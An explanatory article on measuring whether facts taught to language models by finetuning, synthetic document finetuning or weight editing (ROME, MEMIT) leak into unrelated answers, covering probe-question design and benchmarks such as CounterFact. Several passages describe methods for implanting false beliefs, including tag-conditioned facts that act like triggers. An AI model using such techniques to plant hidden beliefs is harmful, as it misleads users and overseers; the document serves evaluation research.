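# Measuring whether facts taught to a language model leak into unrelated questions

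## How facts are taught to a model, and what counts as leakage

People teach a language model new facts after its main training to keep it up to date, to correct its errors, or, in research, to experiment on a model with one false fact in it. Leakage is a change that a taught fact causes in an answer it should not affect. For example, a model taught that one monument stands in Rome may start to put other monuments there, or mention Rome in answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers discuss this problem under several names, mostly locality, specificity, side effects and priming.

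The obvious test is to ask the model questions unrelated to the fact, before and after teaching it, and see whether the answers change. This is hard to do well, partly because many questions would never show a leak and partly because a leak can distort an answer that never mentions the fact.

### Why one change can move other answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes an answer by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. For example, a GPT model reliably predicts "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*).

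These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-J, a model that appears often in this literature, has about six billion of them. The model uses the same layers and matrices to answer a question about the Space Needle as it does for one about the Louvre. Further training adjusts the weights until the wanted words become more probable, and nothing in the procedure keeps the model's other answers from changing unless someone adds a constraint. No one can yet predict from the training text which answers will change. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* starts from the observation that it is still unclear when and how models generalise from new data.

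### Finetuning, synthetic documents and editing

The simplest way to teach a model a fact is ordinary finetuning, which continues training on a few texts that state the fact. Meng and colleagues tried a version that trains a single layer of the model to raise the probability of the new answer. On GPT-J, this made the new answer more likely than the old one in all 2,000 test cases. They then tested prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. If the new fact placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, these prompts would ask about other sights in Paris. The correct answer was more likely than the new one on 83% of these prompts before the training, but on only 10.3% afterwards.

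Some of that damage was general, since the model's text also became much more repetitive. When Meng and colleagues capped how far any weight could move, the score on neighbours recovered to 78.6%, but the new fact held up on fewer than half of the reworded prompts. GPT-J is small by current standards and the finetuning was crude, so the numbers are better evidence of a trade-off between teaching a fact thoroughly and keeping it contained than of how much a current model would leak.

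Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) replaces the bare statement with a large and varied body of text from an imagined world where the statement is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the procedure in detail:

- They write a description of that world, several paragraphs long, with background and supporting reasons.
- A language model proposes kinds of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then ideas for individual documents of each kind, then writes the documents in full, and finally criticises and revises them.
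- They train the target model on the result as if it were pretraining text, the mass of ordinary writing from which a model first learns. The model practises predicting the next token of a document. It does not practise answering questions.

Their runs used 40,000 synthetic documents to teach a single fact to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Julian Minder and colleagues give the same number in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), with about 500 tokens per document, or about 20 million tokens on one topic, such as false tips for baking a cake. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports smaller runs, in which 25 models each learned one fact from a single pass over 10,000 documents. The method also works for material that isn't false. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues used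 synthetic documents to teach a model about its own specification, the text that sets out how it should behave.

Slocum and colleagues took two further steps to reduce leakage. They began each synthetic document with a marker that the model is given but not trained to predict, and they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They found that without these steps the model too readily mentioned the new fact in reply to unrelated queries. Minder and colleagues suspect that a form of overfitting is behind such leakage. Because every document in the set shares a topic, training can make that topic constantly active in the model instead of something it recalls when relevant. In their experiments, mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace they had found in the model's internal activity, though in some cases the model then learned the fact less well.

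Model editing changes chosen weights directly, without using documents. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced by Meng and colleagues. It treats one matrix inside the model as a lookup table, in which the key is a vector that represents the subject and the value is a vector that carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first finds the tower's key by running its name through the model after several short random texts and averaging the resulting vectors. It then searches for a value that makes the model complete a sentence about the tower's location with "Rome" while keeping its completions of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as close as possible to the originals. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value, choosing the change that least disturbs the other stored pairs.

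Least is not zero, and for this method the remainder is easy to work out. Call the Eiffel Tower's key k₀ and the key of some other subject k. From the formula that Meng and colleagues give for the new matrix, it follows that the other subject's value moves in the same direction as the Eiffel Tower's, by this fraction of the distance:

(k₀ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k₀ᵀ C⁻¹ k₀)

C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and dividing by it discounts whatever most keys have in common. The fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower itself and close to 0 for a subject whose key shares nothing distinctive with the tower's. Other Paris landmarks presumably fall somewhere in between. A small push does not necessarily change the answer, because the model keeps writing "Paris" as long as that is the most likely word.

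ROME did well on the neighbour test. In GPT-J, the correct answer remained more likely than the newly taught one on 78.9% of prompts, close to the unedited model's 83%. But the test missed some leakage. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to teach a small GPT-2 model that the Louvre is in Rome. When the text had already mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

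### Intended consequences and leaks

The Eiffel Tower example comes from the same line of work. The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes how a small change to GPT-J's weights teaches the model that the tower is in Rome, and how the model then applies this fact in very different contexts. Here, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the taught fact, and "Rome" is the taught value, the answer that the fact supplies. The original model is the model before the change.

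A model that has properly learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also place the tower in Italy, not just repeat the taught sentence. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post about the limits of the editing method ROME, cites an edited model that puts the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". The model was taught nothing about the basilica, but a tower in Rome would have Roman neighbours. Naming one is therefore an intended consequence, meaning a change that is wanted because it follows from the taught fact. SDF can produce such consequences far from the original fact, though how far they should spread is a separate question. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write smart-oven code and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Using 450°F in those answers would be a sign that the teaching had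 worked.

Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome does not move the Louvre, so a model that has learned only the taught fact will still place the Louvre in Paris. If it answers "Rome", the fact has leaked. A question asked to detect this is called a probe question. Its known answer is "Paris", the correct answer, which the original model already gave reliably. "Rome" is the leak answer because it results from wrongly applying the taught fact to the Louvre.

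Some imagined answers show where the lines fall:

| Question | Original model | After teaching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome | The model has learned the taught fact |
| In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | France | Italy | Intended consequence |
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Rome | Leakage |
| In which country is the Louvre? | France | Italy | Leakage, although "Rome" does not appear |
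| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | A string of nonsense | Probably forgetting |

An answer is contaminated if leakage has altered it, whether or not it contains the taught value. Searching the answers for "Rome" would therefore miss the contaminated answer in the fourth row.

Meng and colleagues report a real case of the same kind. They taught GPT-2 XL that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, then looked at what the model wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan. Under two of the methods they compared, the model also gave Millikan's field as medicine. Under a form of finetuning, it gave his field as "the study of the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". This looks like the same drift, but the answer doesn't contain the word "medicine". Counting the answers that contain the taught value therefore gives only a contamination floor, a minimum that the true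 share of contaminated answers may well exceed. The example is weakened, however, by the fact that the model wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer even before it was taught the fact about Curie. If the model didn't know the answer to begin with, it is hard to tell whether the taught fact displaced its answer or the answer was never stable.

Most terms in the literature describe the absence of leakage. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues define specificity as the absence of unintended side effects. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), uses locality for much the same property. In its example, updating who is president of the United States should not change the model's answer about who is prime minister of the United Kingdom. The survey pairs locality with generality, the requirement that the update also change the answers to rewordings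 of the question and to closely related questions, such as who leads the country. A method can score well on either measure by failing at the other. For example, a model that learns nothing from an update has no leakage, so it scores well on locality but fails at generality.

### Forgetting and benchmark contamination

Forgetting means that the model loses an answer and nothing from the taught fact replaces it. Wang and colleagues list it among the standard risks of finetuning, which can overfit the model to the new data and make it lose knowledge it had. Unlike leakage, forgetting need not depend on what the new documents are about. Training on twenty million tokens about baking might make a model worse at geography, and so might twenty million tokens about tax law. But if the model starts to answer geography questions with oven temperatures, only the baking documents can explain it. Researchers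 can therefore tell forgetting from leakage by training a second copy of the model in the same way on other material and comparing the two copies.

Stray mentions of the training topic and lost ability may not be cleanly separate inside the model. When Minder and colleagues removed the bias towards the training topic from a finetuned model's internal activity, the model got better at predicting unrelated text. The same bias may therefore cause both problems.

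Benchmark contamination is sometimes also called leakage, but it is a different problem. It occurs when a test's questions or answers were in the training data, and it usually makes the model's score too high. Leakage in the sense used here causes a model to get questions wrong that it previously answered correctly, and it can do so even when the training documents contain no probe questions or anything resembling them.

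### Why people measure leakage

Deployed models go out of date. Wang and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which could not describe the latest achievements of the footballer Lionel Messi. Retraining a large model every time a fact changes is expensive, so researchers are interested in changing one fact at a time. Someone who does this to a widely used model needs to know what else changed, because users will also ask about unrelated subjects.

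Leakage is also a concern when correcting a model's errors, and the benefit is less certain. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly and applied leading editing methods to them one at a time. In realistic question answering, the edited models were right only 38.5% of the time on average, far below what earlier papers had reported. If corrections succeed this rarely, even modest leakage could outweigh their benefit.

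Researchers have a stricter requirement when they give a model one chosen false belief to study how it affects behaviour, or to test methods for finding such beliefs. They want the model to be normal in every other respect. If the belief has leaked, a difference in behaviour may come from the leak and not from the belief, and a detection method may succeed by using clues that a naturally trained model would not contain. Minder and colleagues raise the second problem. In the models they examined, including some trained with SDF, the internal activity on the first few tokens of random web text was enough to reveal the training topic. *What happens when you train models on false facts* provides some evidence against leakage. It used a classifier on internal activity to identify which statements a model represents as true, and found that control beliefs in Llama-3 8B stayed largely stable compared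 with other categories of belief. The two findings are compatible, since a model can keep its other beliefs stable while the new topic still affects how it processes unrelated text.

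## Deciding which questions a taught fact should leave unchanged

Counting leaks requires first deciding which answers should stay the same. A change from "France" to "Italy", for example, can be an intended consequence of the taught fact for one question and a leak for another. A leakage test therefore starts by sorting candidate questions into those whose answers should change and those whose answers should not. Probe questions come only from the second group, and choosing good ones is a further step.

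Researchers have several names for this division. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects, and calls questions in that set in-scope and all others out-of-scope. Other work calls the corresponding facts "entailed" and "neutral".

### A rule in terms of probability

Suppose that R is the taught fact and B is some other claim. P(B) is the probability of B before taking R into account, and P(B | R) is its probability on the assumption that R is true. B should stay where it was when

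P(B | R) ≈ P(B)

and should move when the two differ noticeably. The idea comes from Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how a rational person's degrees of belief should respond to new information. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat that theory as the standard against which to judge an edited model.

If a model is taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the probability it gives to "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" should rise from almost 0 to almost 1, and the probability it gives to "The Louvre is in Paris" should stay near 1. The probabilities of some other claims should change by less. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate and not an invertebrate, which should change one's confidence that the animal is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much. Small shifts like this matter little in a test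 that scores written answers, as long as the best answer remains the same.

Bayes' theorem gives another way to apply the rule. It implies that

P(B | R) / P(B) = P(R | B) / P(R)

so B should stay put whenever learning B would leave R about as likely as before. This direction is sometimes easier to judge. Finding out that the Louvre is in Paris tells nobody whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

These probabilities depend on a person's background beliefs, so, as Hase and colleagues point out, two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A surprising answer from an edited model may therefore reflect an unusual background belief rather than a fault in the editing. They knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked for this. A leakage test can avoid much of the problem by using only questions with a known answer, for which P(B) starts close to 1. The tester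 then only has to judge whether R would lower it.

The rule is also harder to apply when the taught fact is false. Someone who discovered that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would start to doubt other things they had read about Paris, perhaps including where the Louvre is, so some leaks would be acceptable under a literal reading of the rule. Testers normally have in mind a world that differs from ours only in the taught fact and what follows from it. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis proposed comparing possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Hase and colleagues discuss his approach and find that it gives satisfying results in some cases but no clear result in others.

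In one artificial setting, researchers could compute exactly how probable related claims should be after an edit. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to provide the correct probabilities. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. No such reference exists for a model trained on ordinary text, so people have to judge for themselves which answers an edit should change.

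### Why distance in topic is a poor guide

It is tempting to skip this judgement and sort by topic, on the assumption that questions close to the taught fact should change and distant ones should not. The experiments of Slocum and colleagues show what is wrong with the second half of that assumption. They wanted to know how deeply a model comes to believe a false fact, and they used 24 facts of varying plausibility:

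- Nine are egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law or that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F.
- Five are subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five are false versions of events from before the model's training data ended, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022.
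- Five concern later events, such as that President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days.

The researchers taught each fact by prompting, by model editing and by SDF, then asked questions several steps removed from it. A judge decided whether each response fitted the false fact or the truth better, and ambiguous responses were left out. One question was about a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, so the correct estimate would presumably be higher if cakes really baked at 450°F. Budgeting is only distantly related to cake recipes, but P(B | R) differs from P(B), so the answer should change. Similarly, teaching a model the inverse cube law rightly affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

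The answers to questions close to the taught fact often should not change. Mitchell and colleagues call such questions hard out-of-scope examples. In one, the model learns that the ship USS Lawrence is a Gearing-class destroyer and is asked about a different ship, USS Sumner.

Unrelated questions about the same subject are even closer to the taught fact. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports results on such questions for SERAC, an editing system built by Mitchell and colleagues that leaves the original model alone and stores new facts in a separate memory. A small classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of a stored fact, and if it does, another model answers instead of the original. SERAC preserved the original behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects but only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the same subject,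 probably because the classifier had learned to treat a matching subject as a sign of relevance. Adding counterexamples to the classifier's training data raised the latter figure to 63.4%, and a different method, EREN, reached 95.9%.

Datasets can also mislabel related claims as out-of-scope. In one fact-checking example from Mitchell and colleagues, the taught statement is that only 7 of the 16 teams in the AFC, a conference of American football teams, reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The example labels as out-of-scope the claim that fewer than half of the teams did so between 1995 and 2017. But this claim follows from the taught statement, because no more than those 7 teams could have reached the Super Bowl in the shorter period.

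### Sorting by relation

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) sorted the questions more systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They treated each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the musician Prince, sibling, and Tyka Nelson. They defined six categories of question and illustrated them with the false fact that Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling.

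| Category | Example question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes, they now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes, they now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
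| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson a sibling of Prince? | No, a new sibling does not replace her |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

To produce questions in bulk, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations from Wikidata and listed by hand the other relations that depend on each one. For instance, changing someone's mother can change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Relations not on a relation's list supply questions whose answers should stay the same. People judge each relation once, and a program then applies that judgement to thousands of facts.

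The edited models did badly on some of the facts they should have kept. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Afterwards, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 34% to 39% of the relation specificity questions, depending on the editing method. ROME scored 37.6%, although its edits had looked well contained in the neighbour test that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-J. The two tests use different models and scoring, and some of the lost answers may be due to forgetting rather than leakage. Still, the neighbour test has no questions about the edited subject itself, so it could not have revealed this damage.

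Facts also differ in how many other facts they should change, a property that Cohen and colleagues call severity. Giving Prince a new sibling should change relatively few other facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and much else. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that basic arithmetic gives different results in different places, and it is hard to think of a numerical question whose answer should clearly stay the same. Leakage is easier to measure with a fact that should change few others.

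Deciding which questions should stay unchanged is harder when a model is taught several facts at once. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of a batch of edits as the union of the individual scopes, so a question should stay unchanged only if it is outside the scope of every edit. This isn't quite right, because facts can interact. Suppose a model is taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that Rome is in France. The first fact alone would change the tower's country to Italy, but with both facts the country should remain France.

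Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. For example, changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their benchmark does not test this. They explain that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

### When the taught fact seems to contradict the known answer

Some questions belong in the unchanged group even though the taught sentence, read alone, contradicts their known answers. Writing R out in full, including its subject and whatever the training text said about its status, removes the conflict.

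The simplest case is a fact about another subject, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Likewise, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F should still recommend a low oven temperature for meringues.

The choice is less obvious when the training documents present the fact as false or fictional. Suppose they deny that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, or mention its move there only as the plot of a novel. R then supports the known answer or has no bearing on it, so even the most direct question, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", belongs in the unchanged group. Only answers to questions about the denial or the novel should change.

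Models often fail this test. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) trained models on documents with warnings that the claims in them were false. Belief in the claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings.

Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. In one version, they said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were false. Both disclaimers reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones, even though the model easily identified the documents as false when asked.

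Telling the model to pretend worked better. The researchers trained a model on conversations instead of documents, and each conversation began by saying that the facts were false and instructing the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed this instruction, the model no longer answered as if the facts were true. A similar instruction at the top of documents was only partly effective. The researchers suspect that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

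If a model believes a claim despite a disclaimer, whether that counts as leakage depends on what the trainer wanted. Slocum and colleagues were trying to implant beliefs, so for them such belief was a strength of SDF. For someone training a model on fact-checking articles, it would be a leak.

A taught fact can also be meant to apply only under a certain condition. Sutradhar and Roger, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. The fact should affect the model's answers only when the tag is present; otherwise, the model should answer as it did before training. Whether the fact should change the answer to a given question can therefore depend on the prompt.

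They used the model's behaviour without the tag to choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a false fact in the tag, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached the same level of belief within 64 steps at all three rates they tried. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest rate, 6 × 10⁻⁵. At 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, the model came to believe the facts even when the prompt didn't supply them. A test that always included the tag would have shown no difference between the three rates.

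A low learning rate was not enough by itself to prevent leakage. In a separate comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained models only on tagged documents. Without the tag, these models leaked at a rate of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest, against a reference value of 0.10 for ordinary SDF on one fact at a time. They therefore added ordinary instructions to the training data, with the tag absent, empty or filled with an irrelevant fact, and paired them with the original model's own answers. A tester can check each of these conditions separately. It is also worth testing whether the model still asserts the false version of a fact when the tag contains the true one. The model did not do so at any of the three learning rates.

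### Questions on which people disagree

Suppose a model is taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and is then asked for the most visited sight in Paris. Its answer has to change if the original model said the Eiffel Tower. If the original answer was the Louvre, it should stay the same, because removing a competitor would, if anything, make the Louvre more likely to rank first. It is less clear what should happen to a question about how many people visit the Louvre each year, since Paris might attract fewer tourists without the tower.

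The date of the move also matters. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If the tower has always stood in Rome, then either the fair took place there or the tower had some other purpose. If someone moved it last year, the fair's history is unchanged. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context. Their example is an edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London with no further context. They also discuss facts that could be true in several ways. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, Canadian or something else.

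Even the Prince example is open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues list his mother among the facts that should stay the same when a model is taught that Carminowe is his sibling. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a rule that siblings share a mother, and under that rule Prince's mother could change to Carminowe's.

Slocum and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by writing the background down. They generate documents from a long description, which can specify uncertain consequences in advance, such as whether a year on Earth stays the same length under an inverse cube law of gravity. But the added details become part of the taught fact. Their description of cake baking also includes frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, so the answer to a question about how much vanilla to use should now change too. Whoever sorts the questions therefore needs the whole description, not just its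 main claim.

Some disagreements concern what an answer mentions rather than what it claims. One of the 24 facts is that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. If someone asks how the agency evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, Relyvrio is a reasonable example to bring up. It is out of place in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy, even though mentioning it contradicts nothing in the original answer. Testers must decide beforehand whether a stray mention like this counts as a change.

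Other questions will remain doubtful whatever the description includes, so it is important to sort the questions before training. Someone who has already seen the new answers can too easily decide that an awkward change was an intended consequence. It also helps if several people sort the questions independently, each with the full description and the known answers. They can ask whether the known answer would still be correct if the description were true and the world were otherwise as similar to ours as possible. Questions on which everyone says yes form the unchanged group, and those on which people disagree or can't tell should get a separate score.

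Suppose raters agree that the answers to 80 questions should stay unchanged and disagree about another 20. After teaching, 8 of the 80 agreed answers and 12 of the 20 disputed ones have changed. If the taught fact caused all the changes, the leakage rate on the agreed questions is 10%. Pooling all 100 questions raises it to 20%, but some raters would have called the additional changes correct. Dropping the disputed questions would hide up to 12 leaks.

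## Choosing questions whose correct answer a leak would change

Some questions can't detect leakage, even though the taught fact shouldn't affect their answers. Teaching a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, shouldn't change where it places the Colosseum. But the Colosseum is in Rome, so a model that had started to place every monument there would still answer correctly.

### Four conditions for a probe question

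A good probe question meets four conditions:

- The taught fact does not bear on it.
- The tester knows the correct answer.
- The original model gives that answer reliably, whatever the wording.
- The leak answer differs from the correct answer.

If the taught fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "In which city is the Louvre?" should meet all four for any model that answers questions about Paris accurately.

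If a question chosen as unrelated does depend on the taught fact, a model that has learned the fact properly will change its answer, and the test will wrongly count the change as a leak. Careful sorting makes this error less common but doesn't eliminate it. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically assembled related facts for edits from three datasets and then inspected a sample. On average, 95.4% of the facts marked for preservation were marked correctly. A perfect editing method could therefore appear to leak on almost 5% of questions about such facts.

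If a question has no agreed answer, such as which Paris museum is the most beautiful, the tester can see that the model's answer has changed but not whether it has got worse.

Reliability matters because an unstable answer can change by chance. Suppose the original model answers each of 100 questions correctly 80% of the time. If the tester asks each question once after teaching, about 20 answers will be wrong even if nothing has leaked. Answers can also change with the wording of a question, so a single wording is poor evidence of what a model knows. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected facts that language models got wrong, then asked the unedited models about the same facts in reworded, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The models answered some of these correctly.

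One remedy is to be strict about which facts to use. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment that kept facts the model knew very well and facts it did not know, and left out everything in between. A tester could also require ten correct answers out of ten. A question the model gets right 80% of the time would pass only 11% of the time, while one it gets right 99% of the time would pass 90% of the time. Because some questions pass by luck, the tester should ask the original model the surviving questions again and use the new answers as the baseline.

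However, strict screening may make the test understate leakage into facts that the model has learned less well, because the facts it has learned best are probably also the hardest to dislodge.

Questions like the one about the Colosseum, where a leak would produce the correct answer, lower the measured leakage rate. If 20 out of 100 questions have this flaw and the fact leaks into half of the other 80, the measured rate will be 40% instead of 50%.

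Some questions have no natural leak answer. "Rome" cannot be the boiling point of water, so only a badly damaged model would give it as the answer. The question still has some use, since a stray mention of Rome could turn up in a longer reply. A question about the host city of the 2012 Olympics would be much better, because the correct answer, London, is also a city, and a leak could replace it with "Rome".

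### From close questions to distant ones

Questions that meet the conditions can still differ in how closely they are linked to the taught fact:

| Link to the taught fact | Example question | Known answer | Possible leak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, another subject | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Rome |
| Same subject, another relation | What metal is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron | None obvious |
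| Same theme | Which river flows through Paris? | The Seine | The Tiber |
| No link | In which city was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu | Rome |

If a model is taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, asking where other landmarks are (the same relation with a different subject) shows whether it has learned something too general, such as that famous landmarks are in Rome. Questions about other relations, such as the tower's height, show whether the teaching has disturbed the rest of what the model knows about the tower. The taught value often makes no sense as an answer to this second kind of question, but models sometimes give it anyway. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that learned that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria and then answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks.

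Questions on the same theme can reveal whether the whole setting has drifted from Paris towards Rome. Unlinked questions show whether the taught value now turns up everywhere, and they can catch effects that the meaning of the fact wouldn't suggest. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that an edit can affect seemingly unrelated facts if the model's internal representations of them are similar to that of the edited fact, and that tests built around the edited subject often miss these effects.

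A tester can also measure closeness on a continuous scale. *RippleBench* (2025) presents an automatic pipeline that takes any concept and produces questions increasingly distant from it in meaning. The tester can then plot damage against distance. The paper's experiments were on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, but the same approach would suit a taught fact.

### The neighbourhood prompts of CounterFact

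The neighbour test on which ROME did well consists entirely of questions like the one about the Louvre. Its prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one record, the taught fact is that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. To test for leakage, they wrote prompts about other people whose mother tongue really is French, such as Montesquieu and the politician Léon Blum. The model has to complete, for example, "The native language of Montesquieu is". Each record has ten of these neighbourhood prompts.

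This procedure guarantees that the leak answer differs from the correct one, because every neighbour shares the answer that the edit replaces. The record also lists native English speakers, including George Orwell, for other purposes. Questions about their native language could not detect this leak because the leak answer would be correct, as with the Colosseum in the Eiffel Tower example.

The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts on which the correct answer remains more likely than the taught value. It compares only those two words on each prompt. If the model's most likely completion for Montesquieu became "Italian", the prompt would still pass as long as "French" remained more likely than "English".

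Another weakness is that unedited models already prefer the false answer on roughly a fifth of the prompts. GPT-2 XL passes 78.1% of all the prompts and GPT-J passes 83%. The prompts a model fails before editing don't meet the reliability condition, and a tester who needs a clean measure should drop them.

The bottom of the scale is also misleading, because a model that had lost all relevant knowledge and preferred one word or the other at random would still score about 50%. GPT-J edited with ROME may have come close to this in tests by Huang, Liu and colleagues. After a series of edits using 2,000 CounterFact requests, it scored 51.8% on neighbours and only 56.7% on the taught facts. The model may have kept almost none of its relevant knowledge, although a score of 51.8% could be misread as meaning it had kept half.

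### Putting the taught fact before the question

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made the same prompts harder by placing the taught fact in front of each one, and called the new version CounterFact+. For example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They expected side effects to be more likely when the text had just mentioned the edited subject, as in their example about Obama's birthplace.

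They tested ROME, finetuning with a limit on weight changes, and MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers. These are the neighbourhood scores:

| Method | GPT-J, plain prompt | GPT-J, taught fact first | GPT-2 XL, plain prompt | GPT-2 XL, taught fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 83% | 63% | 78% | 52% |
| Limited finetuning | 79% | 54% | 71% | 38% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 76% | 14% |
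| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 77% | 32% |

Scores fell on the harder prompts even without editing, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the fair comparison is with the unedited model on the same prompts. For GPT-J, ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model on the plain prompts and 30 points below it on the harder ones. With limited finetuning, the gap grew from 4 points to 9. MEMIT had the best score on the plain prompts in both models, but limited finetuning had the best on the harder ones.

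People often mention a subject and then ask about something else, so putting a sentence about the taught fact before an unrelated question resembles ordinary use. A tester should at least ask every probe question both with and without such a sentence. Text that only shares the fact's theme can serve the same purpose.

CounterFact+ still scores only two words, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed also comparing the probabilities of all possible next words. They acknowledged that they had found the weakness by inspecting individual cases by hand, which is slow. The original CounterFact dataset was still in use in 2026, when Huang, Liu and colleagues included specificity on it among their main results, along with measures of how much the whole next-word distribution had changed.

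### Why general knowledge tests show so little

Before CounterFact, researchers often tested edits with zsRE, a question-answering dataset that pairs each edit with a question about one unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these unrelated questions correctly before editing, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of the seven methods that Meng and colleagues tried. Simple finetuning lowered the score by only one percentage point, to 23.2%, but in the CounterFact experiment it cut the same model's neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues explain that zsRE draws its unrelated facts from a huge range of possible facts, while damage is most likely among facts close to the edited one. The low starting accuracy probably also made damage harder to detect, because the model already got most of the questions wrong.

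Later studies of editing with longer texts used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had the same problem. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) compared MMLU with questions they had built for the purpose. They applied seven editing methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct, using passages from two datasets, AKEW and UnKEBench. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.17 points after the AKEW edits and 1.62 points after the UnKEBench edits.

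Their own test had three parts for each edit. The first used a Wikipedia passage on a related topic, from which they excluded any statement about the same subject and relation. The second used a random passage from outside the 100 most relevant ones, and the third was a short, unrelated factual question. They scored the edited model's answers by their similarity to the original model's. On a measure of similarity in meaning, every method lost at least 16.56 points after the AKEW edits and at least 13.76 after the UnKEBench edits.

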